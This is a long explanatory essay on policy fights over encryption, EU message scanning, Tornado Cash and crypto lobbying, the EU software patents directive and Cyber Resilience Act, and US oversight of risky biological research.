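Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to keep the ability to assist investigators. The company may not reveal the notice. Early in 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one targeting Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that leaves the keys to most of a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices, so that Apple cannot read the files. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from British users.

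Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges hearing the dispute in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, describe what has happened since. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

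On November 19, 2026, the judges rejected the government's argument that merely confirming the notice would damage national security. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that they stated that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice". They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and the full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police.

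That ability depends on Apple holding the keys. For files in British iCloud accounts, the result is close to key escrow, with Apple in the role that Clipper gave to two government offices. British users still have end-to-end encryption for iMessage and WhatsApp, but this is the clearest loss since 2000 in a country that had also abandoned key escrow. Privacy International and Liberty, another campaign group, brought their own case and helped win the ruling on secrecy. Pressure from Washington seems to have done more to limit the order, and American officials were mainly protecting American users.

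### Scanning private messages in Europe

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online that could have forced services to search private messages, including encrypted ones. A service can do this through client-side scanning, in which the app checks a picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it. The app usually compares a digital fingerprint of the picture with a list of fingerprints from known abuse images. Supporters point out that the encryption stays intact. Critics reply that the encryption no longer keeps the message private, and that a government could add other material to the list.

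Detecting new child-abuse images or "grooming", in which an adult approaches a child for sex, is harder than finding known images, because the software's results are guesses. On a service carrying a billion pictures a day, a program that wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 false alarms daily. Apple announced a scanning scheme in 2021, limited to known images being uploaded to iCloud, and abandoned it the next year after an outcry from cryptographers and privacy groups.

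*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that both the European Parliament and the member states eventually refused to make services scan encrypted messages. The Parliament took that position in 2023 and the governments in November 2025, a few weeks after Germany had ruled out scanning people who were not under suspicion. Services may still scan messages voluntarily, as Google, Meta, Microsoft and others already do on unencrypted services. A temporary law passed in July 2026 permits this until April 3, 2028, but expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages.

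The negotiators are now arguing over a permanent version. The Parliament wants searches limited to known material and to particular suspects, with a judge's approval. At least nine governments want providers to be free to look for new images and grooming too, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The two sides had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but on December 1 a leaked document revealed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection for them. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports that the German Bar Association warned this could open the way to voluntary client-side scanning. Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against the plans, according to Breyer's *EU Governments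 to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The governments' ambassadors met on December 2, and the next negotiating session is due on December 8.

Opponents have kept compulsory scanning of encrypted messages out of European law for four and a half years, through several draft texts and a parliamentary election. But they have had to defend that result repeatedly, and the Irish proposal appeared only months after the Parliament had written the protection into the temporary law.

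### From digital cash to Tornado Cash

The cypherpunks also wanted electronic money that people could spend as privately as banknotes. David Chaum, an American cryptographer, had designed such a system in the early 1980s, but his company went bankrupt in 1998. Members of the cypherpunks' mailing list tried to design systems that didn't depend on a company. Adam Back proposed deterring junk email by making computers solve puzzles that took processing time, and Wei Dai sketched a currency whose users would keep the accounts themselves. In 2008 a person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto cited both proposals when presenting Bitcoin to a cryptography mailing list. Hal Finney, who had set the Netscape challenge in 1995, received the first Bitcoin payment.

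Bitcoin does not need a bank, but it is not private. It records every payment in a public ledger under account numbers, and anyone who links a number to a person can trace that person's payments. Ethereum, a later network that also runs programs, has the same weakness.

Tornado Cash, released on Ethereum in 2019, was meant to make payments hard to trace. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as one unit of Ethereum's currency, together with a scrambled version of a secret number. Later the user withdraws the money to a new account by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits without revealing which one. A one-time tag prevents anyone from withdrawing the same deposit twice. If a thousand people have deposited the same sum, an observer with no other clues has one chance in a thousand of matching a withdrawal to its deposit.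 In 2020 the developers gave up their power to alter the core program, so nobody could switch it off.

Thieves also used Tornado Cash. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The department accused it of laundering more than $7 billion, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. But $7 billion was roughly the total that had ever passed through it. Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, linked at least $1.5 billion to crime.

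Six users sued, with money from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable programs were not anyone's "property" and so fell outside the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. But in May 2024 a Dutch court had sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions.

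The freedom to publish source code, the part of the 2000 settlement that owed most to the movement, held up fairly well through this. When GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed Tornado Cash's code after the sanctions, the cryptographer Matthew Green reposted it with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. The Treasury then confirmed that Americans could publish and discuss the code. Storm's prosecutors said they were charging him with running a business, not writing software. This has not reassured developers much, because a privacy tool is of little use unless someone runs it.

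### The industry's election money

By then cryptocurrency companies had far more money than the mailing list ever had. Coinbase, the payments firm Ripple and the investors Andreessen Horowitz financed Fairshake, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections. Some $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been sceptical of the industry, and Fairshake took credit when he lost.

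In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The law was a constructive win for the crypto industry. The industry's super PACs probably helped by making legislators nervous, but the industry had also backed Donald Trump, whose family had entered the crypto business.

Two years later, in a similar race, Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him. His win makes Fairshake's claim about 2024 look doubtful, especially since Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points that year while Brown lost by fewer than four. The national mood had changed by 2026, so the comparison does not prove that the money was useless, but it suggests that the money mattered less than the mood.

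Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. In *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that the industry as a whole spent more than $170 million of a roughly $260 million fund. That leaves plenty for the next election, though legislators may now fear such spending less.

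### Whether the industry still carries the movement's aims

A government can often learn more about a cryptocurrency payment than about one made in banknotes, which is nearly the reverse of what the cypherpunks wanted. Most cryptocurrency payments are recorded in public ledgers that the police can search, and large exchanges check their customers' identities. The GENIUS Act also requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. The industry's main goal in Congress has been the Clarity Act, a bill to settle which agencies regulate its markets. This goal is far from that of Timothy May, who imagined cryptography making such agencies powerless.

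However, companies and foundations that grew out of the movement have paid for its court cases. Coinbase supported the six users, and the Ethereum Foundation and the investment firm Paradigm contributed to Storm's defence. The research has continued too. In the post *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), one of Ethereum's founders, describes zero-knowledge proofs spreading into government identity documents and social media. With such a proof, a person could show that she is over 18 without giving her name or date of birth. Buterin argues that the values behind Ethereum apply well beyond money. He has also said that he used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine.

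The second answer is right about many of the engineers and some of the donors, but the first better describes the election spending. Politically, the industry looks more like the movement's ally than its heir, and it helps most when protecting privacy is also profitable. The version of the Clarity Act that passed the House in 2025 would have protected developers who never control their users' money from rules meant for money transmitters. Lang and Price (2026) report in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* that the Senate voted against advancing the Act in September 2026. Developers like Storm are therefore still waiting for that protection, as are the exchanges that wanted the rest of the bill.

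## Open-source developers and two European laws

Open-source developers created their most important rule without asking a legislature for anything. Richard Stallman wanted programs to stay free after other people had changed them. Giving up his copyright would not have achieved this, because a company could have improved a program, kept the new source code secret and sold only the version that computers run. He solved the problem with copyleft, and in 1989 he wrote it into a licence that any programmer could use, the GNU General Public License (GPL). It works in four steps:

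1. A programmer writes a program and automatically owns the copyright. Nobody else may copy, change or distribute the program without permission.
2. The programmer publishes the source code under the GPL, which gives everyone permission to run, study, change and pass on the program, and even to charge for copies.
3. The permission comes with a condition. Anyone who distributes the program, or another program based on it, must offer the source code and use the same licence.
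4. Anyone who breaks the condition loses the permission. If they go on distributing the program they infringe the copyright, and the programmer can sue.

Copyleft needs no new law because nearly every country already has copyright. In 2003 programmers noticed that Linksys was selling a Linux-based wireless router without offering the source code. The Free Software Foundation and others complained, and Linksys published the code. Volunteers used it to start OpenWrt, a free replacement operating system that now runs on many brands of router. In 2004 a Munich court enforced the GPL against another maker of network equipment.

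Copyleft has held up less well as technology has changed. Its condition applies only to people who distribute a program, and in 1989 nearly everyone who supplied software did so by handing over copies. A company that runs a changed program on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet does not distribute it, so the company can keep its changes secret. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation published a stricter licence to cover this case, but far fewer projects use it.

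Stallman calls such programs "free software", meaning that users are free to run, study, change and share them. In February 1998, people at a small meeting in Palo Alto adopted a rival label, "open source", which Christine Peterson had suggested, because businesses tended to think that "free" meant costing nothing. Eric Raymond and Bruce Perens then founded the Open Source Initiative, which approves licences. The two labels cover almost the same programs, including many under permissive licences, which have no copyleft condition, but their supporters give different reasons for favouring such programs. Stallman thinks it wrong to deny users these freedoms, while Raymond argued that open development produces better software.

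The commercial argument had precedents. Holtgrewe and Werle's *De-Commodifying Software* traces the movement's origins to a campaign for open computer systems in the late 1970s, which owed as much to business strategy and industrial policy as to mutual help among programmers. The new label made it easier for companies to join, and some became useful allies when the movement had to deal with legislators.

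### What copyleft could not prevent

Copyleft does not protect programmers from other people's patents. Copyright covers the text of a program, so someone who writes different code to do the same job has not infringed it. A patent covers the method, so a programmer can infringe it without copying any code. *The day after the Computer-Implemented Inventions Directive* (Fotinopoulos, 2007) gives the example of an IBM patent on a way of handling windows on a screen.

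Patent licences were a particular problem for people who gave their programs away. A company can pay a royalty on each copy it sells, but a volunteer has no sales to pay it from and usually doesn't know how many copies exist. The GPL also forbids anyone to distribute a program it covers if a patent licence would require recipients to pay to redistribute the program.

The European Patent Convention of 1973 bars patents on computer programs, but only when the application concerns a program "as such". The European Patent Office, which the convention created and which is not part of the European Union, interpreted this exclusion narrowly. In two IBM cases in the late 1990s, its appeal board held that a program could be patented if it had a "further" technical effect, beyond the ordinary electrical activity of a computer running software. The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII),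 which programmers had founded in 1999 to oppose software patents, estimated that the office had granted 20,000 to 30,000 of them by 2004.

### From the Commission's proposal to Parliament's amendments

The European Commission first raised the subject of software patents in 1997 and later held an online consultation. Leifeld and Haunss (2012), in *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*, report that the consultation drew 1,450 responses in two months, 91 per cent of them against software patents. Respondents to such a consultation are not a representative sample, but they showed the Commission that it had organized opponents. In February 2002 the Commission still proposed a directive "on the patentability of computer-implemented inventions", which would have brought national laws into line with what the patent office was already doing.

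The European Parliament debated the proposal first and rewrote it on September 24, 2003. Members voted to exclude from patenting any software that carried out a business or mathematical method and had no technical effect beyond the normal workings of the computer. They also voted that using a patented technique to make two computer systems work together would not count as infringement. The FFII had wanted Parliament to reject the proposal but changed its mind after the vote. "This is now our directive too," its president, Hartmut Pilch, told reporters, according to IT World Canada's *EU lobbyists support Parliament patent stance*.

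The directive also needed the approval of the Council, where national ministers vote. On May 18, 2004, the ministers agreed on a text that removed nearly all of Parliament's restrictions. Their majority soon looked uncertain. Times Higher Education's *EU software patent directive under attack* (2004) reported that the lower house of the Dutch parliament had told its minister to change his vote to an abstention, and that officials in other countries said their ministers' votes had not reflected their governments' positions. Poland's objections delayed the formal decision for months. In February 2005 Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal and start again. The Commission refused, and in March the Council formally adopted the ministers' text.

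### Volunteers against a trade association

The FFII relied mainly on unpaid people. *Remember July 6th, 2005* (Combes, 2012), a campaigner's history of the vote, quotes one of them, Alberto Barrionuevo: "Almost no one of us got paid a salary for doing lobbying." Programmers and small-business owners studied the drafts, found each other online and went to see their own members of Parliament, who seldom heard from constituents about patent law. To answer the claim that business wanted the directive, the FFII collected the names of 1,948 small and medium-sized firms under the label "Economic Majority". Its supporters wore yellow T-shirts reading "Power to Parliament", a slogan that appealed to members who felt that the Council and the Commission had ignored them.

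The movement also had industry allies. Red Hat, which sells services for Linux, opposed the directive, as did Sun Microsystems and the browser maker Opera. Red Hat, the database company MySQL and the German internet provider 1&1 sponsored a separate campaign run by Florian Mueller, a software developer. Even the large companies were divided over the directive, according to an analysis of press coverage by Leifeld and Haunss (2010), *A Comparison between Political Claims Analysis and Discourse Network Analysis*.

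Most of the largest technology companies supported the directive through EICTA, a trade association whose members included Microsoft, IBM, Nokia, Philips and Apple. EICTA denied that it wanted software patents. In 2004 its director general, Mark MacGann, told the legal news service Out-Law that the industry was "united in its rejection of patenting of software". He said the directive concerned two-thirds of all inventions in European high technology, including phones and household appliances that contain software. Without it, he said, the work of several hundred thousand researchers would be at risk. Opponents replied that the Council's text never defined "technical", so the patent office could go on treating almost any software as technical.

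The industry spent about €4 million in the last phase of the fight, according to an INSEAD business school case study that Leifeld and Haunss cite. The FFII said its opponents had spent "many millions". Its *Patent lobbyists "wasted millions, deny defeat" in EU software patent battle* (2005) described dozens of full-time lobbyists, a hired former president of Parliament, and free ice cream for more than 500 people. On the eve of the vote, the companies' supporters hired a yacht to sail past the Parliament building in Strasbourg, and campaigners paddled in front of it in two canoes with placards.

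### Why both sides voted no

On July 6, 2005, Parliament rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. It had never before rejected a proposal at this stage, after the Council had agreed on a text. The margin was wide even though Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister who was steering the directive through Parliament, had told members that they were split fifty-fifty. *Patent law* (2005), the European Parliament's official summary of the vote, records his explanation that all the political groups chose rejection rather than risk a result they could not accept.

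The voting rules made that risk real. Parliament had 732 seats, and at second reading it needed an absolute majority, 367 votes, to amend or reject the Council's text. If it did neither, the text would become law. Only 680 members voted that day, so an amendment backed by half of them would have failed. Pilch nevertheless thought that most of the 21 cross-party amendments were about to pass. Members would have voted on them one at a time, and nobody could be sure which combination would survive. eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* (2005) reported that Toine Manders, a Liberal member who favoured looser limits on patents, warned that the directive might "shoot in all kinds of directions like a firecracker".

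The companies wanted the Council's text most and Parliament's amendments least, while the FFII had the opposite preferences. Each side's second choice was no directive. EICTA had held this position since soon after the first vote in 2003. Out-Law's *Software patent Directive changes go too far, says EICTA* reports that it said then that it would rather see the whole proposal withdrawn than accept Parliament's version. Without a directive, its members would keep the patents they already had. The FFII also recommended rejection. In its press release *Parliament says No to Software Patents* (2005), Pilch said there would have been little point in passing amendments, given how the Council and the Commission had treated the last set.

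Both sides claimed to have won. Mueller asked how the companies could be happy when they had opposed a fresh start in February and had celebrated less than three weeks earlier, after a committee refused to back the main amendments. He was right that they had lost the law they wanted, but they had also avoided a law under which many of them would have lost their patents.

### What the argument in the newspapers can explain

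Leifeld and Haunss tried to find out why the side with less money did so well. They took 124 newspaper articles published in Germany, Britain, France and Poland between 1997 and 2005 and recorded every statement that gave a reason for or against the directive, which produced 338 usable statements. They then drew a network linking people and organizations that had used the same argument in the same direction, with thicker lines between those that shared more arguments.

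The network split into two camps with almost nothing connecting them. The opponents' camp was larger throughout, with about twenty active members to the supporters' ten in the early years, and 36 to 26 at the end. The two camps often fought over the same subjects, which the researchers counted:

| Subject of the argument | Statements against the directive | Statements for it |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of small firms | 41 | 14 |
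| Innovation and the spread of knowledge | 29 | 18 |
| Monopolies | 23 | 1 |
| Democratic procedure | 20 | 2 |
| Competitiveness of the European economy | 7 | 17 |

Besides complaining about corporate power, the opponents took the supporters' best subject, innovation, and tied it to small firms, which politicians of every party like to be seen helping. Leifeld and Haunss conclude that the opponents' dominance of the debate was a key reason for the directive's defeat, though they concede that it may be impossible to measure how far it swayed any individual member of Parliament. They add that the €4 million possibly saved the industry from a directive that clearly banned software patents.

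Their explanation fits the 2003 vote better than the 2005 one. In 2003 Parliament adopted most of the opponents' position against the wishes of the Commission and the largest companies. In 2005 the companies' supporters also voted for rejection, so the size of the majority is little evidence of who had won the argument. The explanation may also partly reverse cause and effect. Newspapers pay attention to a side that is doing well, so some of the opponents' prominence may have resulted from their success in Parliament.

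Even so, without the programmers' campaign, Parliament would probably have approved something close to the Commission's proposal in 2003. In 1997 nearly everyone expected patent specialists to settle the matter among themselves, and no other organized group had both the knowledge and the motive to stop them. The final rejection also depended on Parliament's quarrel with the Council, which the campaigners exploited but did not create.

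### What the patent office did next

The blocking win has lasted in that the European Union still has no law on software patents, but it left the patent office free to carry on as before. Soon after the vote, the office's appeal board allowed a claim by the games company Konami for a football video game that marked the active player with a ring around his foot. An earlier game had used a small triangle above his head. The board reasoned that other players were less likely to hide the ring than the triangle, and that making a marker easier to see was a technical matter.

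The office does refuse some applications. It rejected one from Hitachi for an auction method, reasoning that changing the rules of an auction avoids a technical problem without solving it. It now usually accepts that anything involving a computer gets past the ban on programs "as such", and then asks whether the invention solves a technical problem in a non-obvious way. Its highest board confirmed this approach in 2021 in a case about computer simulations. In 2024 computer technology, which includes hardware, became the field with the most applications.

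Fotinopoulos thought that the supporters of software patents had in one sense succeeded. The directive would have moved the question into EU law, where the European Court of Justice could have overruled the patent office. After the rejection, no EU court or parliament could do so. Rocard had warned the office in 2005 that if it continued to make "judicial errors", a majority in Parliament would stop them. Parliament has passed no law to do this in the 21 years since.

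The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, changed how owners enforce these patents. Previously, the owner of a European patent normally had to sue in one country after another. One ruling by the new court can stop a product in all the countries that have joined (18 by late 2024). Combes had complained in 2012 that this plan would make trivial patents enforceable across Europe without setting any standard for their quality. A company or programmer with enough money for lawyers can also use the court to get a bad patent revoked in all those countries at once. The court did not change what people can patent. The ban on programs "as such" still applies, and the patent office is still the first to decide what those words mean.

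Open-source software still flourished, partly because large companies came to depend on it. In November 2005, four months after the vote, IBM, Philips and three other companies set up the Open Invention Network, whose members promise not to use their patents against Linux and related programs. IBM and Philips had both supported the directive. Microsoft, which had claimed in 2007 that Linux and other free programs infringed 235 of its patents, joined in 2018. This private agreement has probably helped Linux developers more than the vote in Strasbourg did, but it does not restrain firms that make no products and earn their money by suing over patents.

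### The Cyber Resilience Act

The next European law to alarm open-source developers was the Cyber Resilience Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2022. It makes companies responsible for the security of any product with software in it, from baby monitors to operating systems. Manufacturers must design their products securely, supply updates and report serious flaws. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

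The proposal exempted open-source software unless someone supplied it "in the course of a commercial activity", but that phrase was vague. Many projects accept donations, sell support or employ a few developers, and the foundations that look after the largest ones get much of their money from companies. Under a strict reading, a charity that gave away a program could have had the same duties as a manufacturer such as Samsung. Since up to 90 per cent of new software contains some open-source code, the effects would have spread well beyond charities.

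This time professionals did most of the work. Volunteer projects by then had foundations with lawyers and policy staff. In April 2023 about a dozen organizations, including the Eclipse Foundation, the Linux Foundation's European branch and the Open Source Initiative, complained in an open letter that lawmakers had not consulted them properly. Their staff then spent months explaining to officials and members of Parliament how open-source projects work. Lasota, in *The CRA and the Challenges of Regulating Cybersecurity in Open Environments*, credits this joint effort with broad changes to the text. He worked for the Free Software Foundation Europe, one of the groups involved, but an outside law firm, Taylor Wessing, also describes the most important change, a new legal category called the "open-source software steward", as an attempt to meet the developers' concerns.

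Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 517 votes to 12, with 78 abstentions, and it entered into force that December. A steward is an organization that gives lasting, systematic support to particular open-source programs meant for commercial use, and keeps those programs viable, without being their manufacturer. Individuals cannot be stewards. The Act sorts people and organizations roughly as follows:

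| Who | Main duties | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who contributes code to another person's project, or publishes a program without making money from it | None | None |
| A steward, such as a foundation that maintains code which companies build into their products | Keep a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | None |
| A manufacturer, including a company that sells its own open-source program | Design securely, assess the product before sale, supply updates, report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of turnover |

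In December 2021 attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a small program that records what other software does. Volunteers maintained it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of commercial products contained it. If the same thing happened once the whole Act applied, each company selling an affected product would have to report the attacks, fix its product, tell Log4j's maintainers about the flaw, and share with them any fix it had written. Apache would probably count as a steward and need a policy for handling such flaws, but the volunteers would have no obligations to the authorities.

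### How the Act is working in 2026

Only the reporting duty applies so far, and only to manufacturers. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products have had 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Stewards' duties begin on December 11, 2027, along with the rest of the Act, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026). OpenSSF, a security group within the Linux Foundation, expects maintainers to notice the change sooner, because manufacturers who trace a flaw to an open-source component will write to them for help.

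The Act has had an untidy start. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a stocktaking for French developers, reports that manufacturers have to type their reports by hand into about twenty fields on the official website, which accepts no attachments. In mid-September the EU had still not published any of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, and a planned scheme for certifying the security of open-source programs did not exist. No one had settled who would pay maintainers for the extra work. In June, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a warning from OpenSSF that 66 per cent of open-source practitioners were unaware of the deadline and unprepared for it. Many of them will have no duties under the Act, but some may count as manufacturers without knowing it.

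The boundary between stewards and manufacturers is also less settled than the foundations would like. Many companies give away one edition of a program and sell another. Fermigier points out that the English text requires a steward to be "other than a manufacturer", which seems to rule out any company that manufactures anything. The French text has "other than *the* manufacturer", so a company could be the steward of one program and the manufacturer of another. All 24 language versions have equal legal force. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance that is more permissive than either version. It lets a company be the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of the free edition of the same program, but the Commission describes the guidance as non-binding.

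The foundations had an easier task than opponents of the patents directive. No powerful group stood to gain from making charities liable, and big companies wanted the code they relied on to remain available. Microsoft and Siemens had supported the patents directive, but Heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that both now belong to a working group, founded by the Eclipse Foundation, that helps open-source projects comply with the Act. Lawmakers would probably have given volunteers clearer protection anyway, since the Commission had never meant to regulate hobbyists. The foundations are more likely to deserve credit for the steward category, because it solved a problem that few people outside them had noticed.

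This win is constructive but limited, because the movement had not asked for the Act and secured only gentler treatment under it. The exemption from fines is in the statute, so removing it would take a new law approved by both Parliament and the Council. But the Commission can revise its guidance on its own, and companies that publish a free edition alongside a paid one are relying on that guidance to keep their lighter duties.

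## Biologists and the oversight of dangerous research

Open-source developers could write their own rule into a licence because they owned the code. Biologists used research grants in a similar way. By the 1970s one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), funded most academic biology in the United States, so it could set rules for nearly every university laboratory through conditions on its grants, without a vote in Congress. Biologists who wanted oversight have relied on grant conditions ever since, first for gene splicing, then for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and lately for orders of synthetic DNA. The gene-splicing rules are still in force after fifty years, but the rules for the other two have changed with almost every president.

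### From a letter to a grant condition

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried that a bacterium carrying a gene from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

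About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how the moratorium should end. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Experiments that seemed safe would need only ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones would need sealed rooms or bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside, and a few would be postponed. Watson had changed his mind by then and thought the restrictions unnecessary. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if someone got hurt, which probably helped the majority agree. The organizers had also kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda, which made agreement easier but has drawn criticism ever since.

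The NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. By the end of the decade, the system worked roughly like this:

1. A researcher described the planned experiment and the precautions it needed.
2. A biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution checked the plan.
3. The NIH and its advisory committee judged the riskiest and most novel cases.
4. If a laboratory broke the rules, the NIH could withdraw the grant, or even stop paying for any recombinant DNA work at that institution.

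In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approvals he needed. The NIH responded by withdrawing some of his grants.

Private companies were outside the system, though most promised to follow the guidelines. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills that would have put the rules into law, in many cases for companies too. Biologists who had supported the guidelines lobbied against the bills, fearing that Congress would freeze rules that ought to change with the evidence, and none of the bills passed. Within about two years, the biologists had won the guidelines and blocked laws that would have made them harder to revise.

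The NIH used this flexibility to relax the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards. No accident had happened, and new experiments suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little or no advance approval. In 1982 the advisory committee considered making the guidelines voluntary, but chose to simplify them instead.

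The local biosafety committees still operate. An institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the guidelines to all such research, including work funded by companies or charities. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that the NIH explicitly extended the guidelines to synthetic DNA in 2013 and has recently been reviewing all its biosafety policies.

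The guidelines have outlasted nine changes of president, partly because they now require so little of most laboratories. The public was alarmed enough that some kind of rule would probably have come even without Berg's letter. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months. But without the letter, the rule would probably have come later, and politicians would have had more say in it.

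### Two camps of experts

The next generation could not agree on what to ask for. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had both used NIH money for the H5N1 experiments on ferrets that caused the dispute of 2011. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. A federal advisory board asked the two journals handling the papers to leave out key details. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. The board reversed itself in March after reading revised versions, though it backed Fouchier's paper by only 12 votes to 6. The journals published both papers in full.

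Two rival groups formed within weeks of each other in the summer of 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The Cambridge Working Group, whose founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, wanted to curtail experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen until someone had properly weighed the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, whose supporters included Fouchier, argued that such research was essential and that laboratories could already do it safely.

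The two camps gave very different estimates of the risk that a laboratory would start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of accidents in American high-containment laboratories, which suggested about a 0.2 per cent chance per laboratory per year that a worker would be infected. They put the chance that one such infection would start a pandemic at 5 to 60 per cent, which gave a risk of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent a year for each laboratory. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the risk would be between 1 and 10 per cent. Fouchier thought these records irrelevant to a laboratory like his, with its extra precautions and vaccinated staff, and estimated that it would start a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Both estimates were hard to test because they multiplied several uncertain numbers, and both camps had scientific credentials, so officials could not settle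 the matter by deferring to the experts.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause included a formal study of risks and benefits and was close to what the Cambridge group had asked for. It affected about twenty projects, and the NIH later let about half of them resume. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead required a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services to review certain proposals before the NIH could fund them. The department kept the members' names secret, and the NIH sent the committee only a handful of projects in five years.

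Covid-19 made the dispute partisan. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory, but many Republicans blamed research in Wuhan that the NIH had helped fund but had not sent to the committee for review. In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told officials to replace it and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

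### What is in force in late 2026

The replacement was due within 120 days but took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, making it spread more easily, and bringing back an extinct one. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition.

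| Date | Federal action | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Review of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | The 2024 policy was to absorb it |
| October 2014 | Funding pause for some influenza, SARS and MERS research | Ended in December 2017 |
| 2017 | Extra review before funding for work on possible pandemic pathogens | The 2024 policy was to absorb it |
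| May 2024 | One broader system of review | Trump ordered its replacement a day before it was due to start |
| May 2025 | Suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | Continues until the new system is working |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding, with review of borderline projects | In force, with agencies phasing it in |

Borderline projects go through several checks. The researcher states in writing whether the work might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps write a risk assessment and a plan for keeping the work outside the banned category. A single national review body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work raises no concern. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal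 funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

The suspension of May 2025 has no fixed end date and lasts until agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. The policy sets a deadline of October 18, 2026, for the review body, but gives two for the guidance, November 17 in one passage and January 16, 2027, in another. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

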